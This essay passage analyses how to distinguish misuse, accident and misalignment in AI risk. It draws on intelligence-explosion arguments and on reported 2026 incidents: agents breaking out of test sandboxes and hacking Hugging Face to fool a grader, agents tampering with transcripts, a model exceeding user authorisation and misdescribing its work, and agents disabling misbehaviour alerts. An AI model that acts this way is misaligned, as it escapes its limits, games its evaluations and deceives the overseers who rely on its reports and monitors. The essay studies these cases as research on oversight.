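The timing probably encouraged the stronger reading. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This was alarming partly because the agents could do it and partly because they chose to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke of giving society time to "harden around some of these new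 capability levels". Hardening is a sensible response to what the agents could do, and it also protects against human hackers, but it doesn't address why the agents attacked companies they had no instructions to attack.

### Faster research and the word "misaligned"

Two months later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, discussed the worry about speed much more fully in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They revive Good's term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. They focus on software because companies can put a better AI system to work on AI research almost immediately, while new chips take years to manufacture.

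Their calculation assumes that AI systems have taken over all the research. If A is the quality of AI software, the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to A, and progress follows

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra researchers speed things up, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, progress fades. With estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

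They acknowledge how uncertain this is. They use estimates of r for three areas of AI research, and in two of them the plausible range extends below 1. Shortages of computing power or long training runs could also slow the process.

The equation has no term for what the systems want, so it applies equally to perfectly loyal AI researchers and to schemers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) separates three claims that people often merge: that AI can assist AI research, that better AI makes this assistance more useful, and that the process could become autonomous enough to sustain itself. It adds that experiments in automated research so far don't establish autonomous, open-ended self-improvement. All three claims are about ability, so someone who accepts them still needs a reason to expect the systems to have bad goals.

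Chan and colleagues describe three dangers of an intelligence explosion, and the test gives different results for each. The first is that ability grows faster than society can adapt. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Viruses spread by themselves, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients individually. This danger requires a malicious or careless person, but not a misaligned system.

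An intelligence explosion could also destroy the checks that stop any one state, company or branch of government from dominating the others. A state could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, or a leader could automate government jobs until a coup needed very few willing people. Better alignment could make these dangers worse if it means that the systems do exactly what their owner wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raised the same concern about misuse.

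Only the danger of losing oversight depends on the systems' goals. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice and fix problems. Then "misaligned AI systems could 'poison' the development of successors" or escape the environments meant to contain them. This argument for catastrophe depends on the systems being misaligned. If they aren't, people still understand less than they used to, but the successors turn out as intended.

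The paper gives some evidence of misalignment. Today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Chan and colleagues also describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July incident coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They don't argue that successors would be misaligned by default, and they write "could" throughout. A charitable reader can therefore treat misalignment as a known problem that faster research would make harder to catch. On this reading, the speed of progress plays the same role as the sudden jump in Garfinkel's account of the classic arguments.

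Chan and colleagues also notice a gap in rules that apply only when a company releases a model. Companies use their research systems internally first, so much of the automation could happen before any outsider sees it. They suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal use. The gap matters more for misalignment than for misuse by customers, because a model could sabotage its successor while only the company is using it.

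### Amodei's swarm

Amodei has published three essays on these risks in 2026, with different emphases. Amodei (2026) opens *The Adolescence of Technology* by saying that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have the maturity to wield it. This image fits misuse and accident better than misalignment, because people hold the power and may use it badly. Elsewhere, though, he lists losing control of AI systems as a risk separate from misuse.

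Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), contains the clearest recent statement of how ability and goals combine to cause harm. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is the July incident, in which he says a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. He argues that a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" could have caused catastrophic damage.

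This easily passes the test, because a swarm with the intended goals would do the exercise and stop, however capable it was. Amodei infers the misalignment from what the agents did, not from their abilities, and then asks what agents with the same inclination would do with more power. His argument has the same form as Arbital's context disaster, except that he starts from misbehaviour that has already happened rather than from an imagined goal.

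The weak point is the word "similar", because misalignment may not stay fixed as ability grows. More capable agents might be less inclined to do this sort of thing if OpenAI and others train against it now that they have seen it. They might instead be more inclined, as Greenblatt would expect if the extra ability came from long reinforcement learning. If the agents wanted only a better score, taking over more computers would gain them little once they had it. If they also cared about protecting the score from correction, they might want far more computers.

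Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is forecasting what the swarm could do and assuming it would be inclined to do it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the warning as one about "sufficiently powerful misaligned agents", which includes both the ability and the inclination.

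He also explains why a pause made little sense to him in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This argument has some merit. The four billing models behaved identically when all they could do was explain the bill, and their goals became visible only when they had new options. A gain in ability can therefore help people study goals, as long as they see the results before the system can do serious harm.

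Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express, he would use the time for alignment with human values, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), testing and "operational excellence". Running a company more carefully mostly prevents accidents. Alignment work deals with a model's goals, and interpretability could help people discover them.

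In his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives misuse and loss of control different causes. Whether someone can misuse a system to build a weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposes legislation with speed limits on self-improving AI, along with audits and independent evaluators inside the companies.

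Amodei and his critics disagree about how hard it is to give a powerful system sound objectives, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise. Evidence of another impressive ability wouldn't settle that disagreement, and the critics don't accuse him of confusing abilities with goals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that people can build much more capable AI safely.

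Some commentators no longer think the distinction matters. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says it is irrelevant to his point whether the summer's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence." His political argument is that the public has now felt the danger, so it will listen to a proposal to slow down. He may be right, but a regulator choosing between stricter rules for setting up tests and a different way of training agents still has to ask what caused the hacks.

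### Where a charitable reading helps

Most of these texts need little defending. Writers who seem to argue from ability to catastrophe usually state the premise about the AI's goals elsewhere, or are making a case for caution that doesn't need it. The table records what remains after a charitable reading.

| Statement | The surprise | The goal premise | Does it run ability and goals together? |
|---|---|---|---|
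| Hendrycks and Mazeika | New abilities or new goals, under one heading | Flawed proxies and distorted subgoals, mostly in other entries | In the heading, but the appendix separates them |
| CeSIA | A strength that its owner doesn't know about | In the preceding chapter, and in an "if" | Yes, it treats deception and power-seeking as capabilities; the context removes only part of the charge |
| Shevlane and colleagues | An ability that developers failed to test for | An explicit assumption, with separate tests of propensity | No |
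| MIT AI Risk Repository | None in particular | Entry 7.1 | No, though one scenario may need both entries |
| Shah, Irpan and colleagues | An ability can feed any of four kinds of harm | The category of misalignment | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Models that see through tests | Systems must use their abilities against control, as well as have them | No, but its stress on missing abilities invites the mistake |
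| Company frameworks | A model crosses a capability threshold | Companies can't rule out a bad goal | Not as a precaution; yes if readers take a crossing as evidence of misalignment |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | What the system turns out to want | Current training won't produce the intended goal | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The speed of progress | None | No, because its request doesn't need one |
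| Chan and colleagues | The speed of progress, and problems that nobody notices | The word "misaligned", with examples from current systems | No, but they give little argument that successors would be misaligned |
| Amodei, September essay | Agents attacked targets nobody had given them | Future swarms keep "a similar level" of misalignment | No; the doubtful step is "similar" |

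## Whether misuse, accident and misalignment can be told apart in real cases

After the hacks of summer 2026, Amodei blamed misaligned agents, while Alberto thought it didn't matter whether the cause was an uncontrollable technology or negligence. Richard Ngo argues more generally against such labels. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he proposes, as a provocation, that people who work on AI risk stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment.

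Ngo observes that researchers disagree about how many kinds of AI risk there are, but they all seem to include misuse and misalignment. He thinks the difference between these two will fade as AI systems turn from tools into agents. Someone who misuses a tool has to do most of the work themselves, while someone who misuses an agent only has to give it an instruction. After that, the agent may do exactly what a misaligned agent would do unprompted, so Ngo doubts that we should sort threats by their first step.

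Suppose a manager who wants to hide overcharging tells the billing model once, in March, to let complaints lapse. By June, a line in an old chat log may be the only visible evidence that the model got this aim from the manager and not from training.

Ngo argues that engineers who try hard to prevent misuse will also do much of the work that prevents misalignment. Both require monitoring. Checking whether a model might suddenly abandon its good behaviour is much like looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change what a model does. If one AI secretly sends another a message that leads it to do harm, the technical problem resembles a jailbreak, in which a person writes input that gets a model to break its rules.

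Ngo also thinks the labels are too coarse for policy. People usually discuss biological weapons as a problem of misuse by terrorists, which is a reason to keep powerful models closed. But he thinks military programmes probably account for most of the worst of these weapons. States will have AI whether or not companies publish their models, and open models might help the defenders. Misalignment threats vary as much, since a misaligned system on a server in the Bahamas is very different from one that a major military uses everywhere.

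Ngo would talk instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, such as terrorist groups and companies that break the law. He says most of the time we don't need to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge of such a group, and its members may not know either. He cares more about size, because people who fear small groups worry that AI will spread too widely, while people who fear large ones worry that it will be too concentrated. He hopes a shared frame would keep AI safety from splitting into two political camps.

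This frame leaves out accidents, as well as misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power, such as Carlsmith's example of an electrical grid that neglects one of two towns. It fits the worst outcomes better than the common ones.

Misuse and misalignment can also make each other worse. Someone who trains a system to attack computer networks rewards it for spreading and persisting against resistance, and the system may carry those habits over to targets nobody chose. People who misuse AI are also likely to be less careful about how they train it. Some of the worst outcomes might therefore begin as misuse and continue as misalignment, and we need both words to describe how one led to the other.

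Carlsmith doubts that the distinction between problems with objectives and other problems will always be deep or easy to draw, though he adds that this doesn't make it useless. If necessary, he writes, we could stop talking about alignment and look only at unintended behaviour, or at catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. Under his definition, alignment is a relation between a system and its developers, so a system can be fully aligned with terrible developers, a consequence Ngo might welcome. For example, if an agent that cares only about making paper clips builds another with the same goal, the second is fully aligned with its maker.

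### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

Even if the labels are worth having, we may not be able to apply them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study how a machine might infer what a person wants from what the person does. They model the person as a reward function R, which scores the possible actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A clear thinker and a muddled one have different planners. The machine sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both parts from it.

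No observer can use behaviour alone to distinguish misuse, accident and misalignment. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Watching for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. If the observer then tries to serve the person's goals without assuming anything about how rational the person is, its choice could be at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

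Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here either. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. Each is hardly longer to write down than the behaviour itself. The sensible explanation, that the person wants to be healthy but is weak-willed about cake, is longer because it has to describe the weakness. And for every sensible explanation there is another, about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically wrong about how to get it. These results depend on the computer language used to measure simplicity, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they hold for any reasonable one.

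A system's choices show its objective only if we also assume something about how good it is at choosing. Suppose a utility's billing model keeps phoning customers when they are out. Its objective may be to let their complaints lapse, and it may correctly identify who is at home. Or its objective may be to reach them, but it misinterprets low meter readings as a sign that someone is home. The phone records fit both explanations equally well.

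The engineer could explain to the model what the readings mean. If the model had them backwards, it should start phoning people who are at home. If it wanted complaints to lapse, it should carry on as before. This test also assumes that the model will use a correction that helps it get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't supply them. They point out that people regularly judge one another's irrationality and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

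The result therefore means that a log of behaviour isn't enough to tell accident from misalignment, but the distinction can still be real. Investigators also know something about how developers trained a system, and they can retrain it or change its instructions to see what happens. Many current models also reason in writing before they act, which provides evidence about aims that a phone record does not, but only if the writing reflects what drives the behaviour.

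### What the labels are for

Someone who knows the cause of a problem can choose a remedy that fits it. Misuse mainly calls for limits on who can use a system and for what. Accidents call for better information, a safer set-up or more skill. Misalignment requires changing the system's aims, or keeping it away from anything important until its aims can be changed.

The similarities Ngo lists mostly concern how to detect a problem. As with the four billing models, systems that do the same harm can need different remedies.

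His idea of coalitions is useful in an emergency. If a group of people and AI systems is trying to seize a power station, the guards have to stop the group whoever is in charge. Who was in charge matters afterwards, and we may be able to find out. If the police arrest the people and the AI carries on, it was pursuing the aim without them. If the AI stops, it may have been following their orders, and other users might be able to run the same model safely.

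A developer can need several remedies at once. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has separate headings for securing research systems, monitoring models' reasoning, training models to be better aligned and responding to incidents, which suggests that the company accepts more than one explanation of what went wrong.

### Better at hacking than the trend suggested

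In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored above the trend set by earlier models on cybersecurity tests. The institute had expected models to improve, but the trend understated how fast. The surprise was only about capability, because the tests measured how well the model could do what testers asked. A high score on them doesn't show that the model had an unwanted aim.

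A high test score harms nobody, so it is not yet a case of misuse, accident or misalignment. It is most directly evidence of a misuse risk, because a criminal with the same access could ask the model to do the same work. That is a reason to restrict access and to fix vulnerable software sooner.

The result would be relevant to misalignment if the model had attacked something outside the test, or if it had deliberately done badly on earlier tests of the same ability.

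The same institute has also measured what models are inclined to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Nobody had asked for those attacks, so the finding concerns what the model tends to do with its ability. No real system was harmed, and a model might behave differently if it could tell it was in a simulation.

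### Tests that reached real organisations

At the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic must have expected the models to attack computers, because that was the purpose of the tests, but it had misjudged the set-up.

Accident is the best label for the case as described. If a demolition crew has the wrong address and skillfully knocks down the wrong house, nobody would conclude that the crew had bad aims, and the way to prevent the mistake is to check the address.

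The label depends on what the models could tell about their targets. If everything they saw suggested that the real organisations were part of the exercise, correcting that belief would have stopped them. If a model recognised that it had reached a real business and kept going to complete the task, misalignment is the better word. The label could differ from one run to the next.

The model's instructions also matter. A model that attacks a second target has overstepped if it was told to attack only the first, but if it was told to attack whatever it found, it did as it was told and the fault lies with the people who wrote the instructions.

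### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident that alarmed Amodei was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of difficult hacking tasks, which OpenAI had meant them to do separately and without internet access.

At the end of that month, Fortune (2026) described the attack as close to an accident, under the heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It reported that the agents had been looking for answers to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's account of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

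A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached the less comfortable conclusion that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, and joined in anyway. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, had spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The agents' instructions had said that only one specified method would count. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

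METR also found a different motive from the one Fortune reported. Many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They wrongly believed it would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

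This false belief explains much of the damage, but it doesn't make the attack an accident, because the agents' willingness to cheat did not depend on it. Had they known the truth, they would have had much less reason to go near Hugging Face. But they would probably still have handed in the answers they had got by cheating, and OpenAI might not have noticed.

Investigators can't easily tell what the agents were trying to do, even when they can read the agents' reasoning. One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. That explains much of the cheating, but METR also describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which it attributes partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI reports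 that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected whatever access might be useful to the others.

Some agents may also have made an honest mistake about who could authorise their actions. One held back because nobody had authorised it to act against Hugging Face, then continued when another agent sent it a "GO" message with a deadline. METR notes that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain why they treated such messages as instructions, but METR didn't investigate this. Other agents saw what the group was doing and refused to join, so the same model could join or refuse with much the same information.

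OpenAI had long known that models cheat on tests, but it had not expected agents in separate tests to find one another, divide up the work and adopt each other's goals. It had also overestimated the barriers around them. So it was wrong about what the agents could do together as well as about what they would do.

The behaviour surprised the people at OpenAI who restarted the tests, but some of their colleagues could have told them to expect something like it. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent communicating without permission and using the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

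Training seems to have contributed. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that fed into the main model involved, it found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that training had then reinforced this. A history like this makes misalignment a better explanation than a one-off error. METR understood that OpenAI had not built the model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. If it had, the behaviour would have been much less surprising.

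The test conditions were also bad. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI wasn't monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI later tested how often a model attacked surrounding systems during the same tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT. The underlying model was the same, so a label for the model may differ from a label for the model as it was set up that week. The better reading is that how well the model kept to limits depended heavily on its surroundings. The result does not prove that the agents' aims were fine and that they only lacked a clear statement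 of the rules, because they had recognised that they were breaking the rules they did have.

The agents' behaviour fits the label "misalignment", though "accident" fits much of what made it possible. The case for misalignment would be weaker if fuller records showed that most of the agents sincerely thought they had permission. If an employee had told them to attack Hugging Face, it would be misuse. If the managers had fully understood the signs in May and gone ahead anyway, the behaviour would still be misaligned, but it would no longer be a goal surprise, much as when Bob buys a strategy system whose aims he already suspects.

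Any label is provisional, because METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, the questions that matter most for the remedy.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

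In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave people. Researchers had not predicted that the training would have this effect.

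The researchers expected the model to write insecure code, because the training examples taught it to, but they did not expect the change to spread so far. GPT-4o could already produce hostile sentences before the extra training, so the experiment didn't reveal a new ability. The surprise was almost entirely about the model's goals, the reverse of the Mythos Preview result.

When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code without the broad misbehaviour. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the request implied about the person answering it. The model seems to have generalised from deceiving its users to something like a malicious character, which did not happen when it was trained to help a teacher.

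Misalignment is the right label for the result, but the result doesn't show that the trained model had acquired a harmful goal. Saying that AI should enslave people isn't the same as working towards it, and the model often answered normally. To show such a goal, one would want to see the model consistently choose harmful options when it could act, not only when it was talking.

A company that trained a model this way by using carelessly collected code would have produced a misaligned one by accident. Someone who did it to make a malicious assistant would be misusing the technology, and the assistant would have the aims its maker intended. The same model can therefore count as misaligned or aligned depending on whose intentions we compare it with, as in Carlsmith's paper-clip example.

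### An upgrade that overstepped more often

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the plan in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

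OpenAI had designed the model to take on more complex tasks with less help, so it intended the increase in ability. Mint reports that the issue was not simply that the model was more powerful. When OpenAI chose an October date, it evidently hadn't expected the upgrade to be worse at keeping within its limits. Misaligned behaviour is the natural description, although this time the tests caught it before release.

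The description would change if the model hadn't understood its limits. Testers could check this by asking it, before it started, to list what it was authorised to do. If its list was wrong, the overstepping was an error, and clearer instructions might prevent it. If the list was right and it overstepped anyway, the problem is how much weight it gives to permission.

A similar check would help with the inaccurate reports. A model that merely loses track of a long job should sometimes claim too little and sometimes too much. If the errors nearly always make the work look better, or the model more obedient, than it was, forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation.

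The case seems to support Greenblatt's expectation that misalignment becomes more likely as systems become more capable, but it may have a narrower cause. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Training a model not to give up may teach it to treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. If so, the cause would be a particular training choice, which developers could reverse without losing the gain in ability. OpenAI said it would investigate.

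A newer case may take longer to settle. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents doing internal coding work had interfered with a system meant to flag misbehaviour. Ghaffary adds that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation yet and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.
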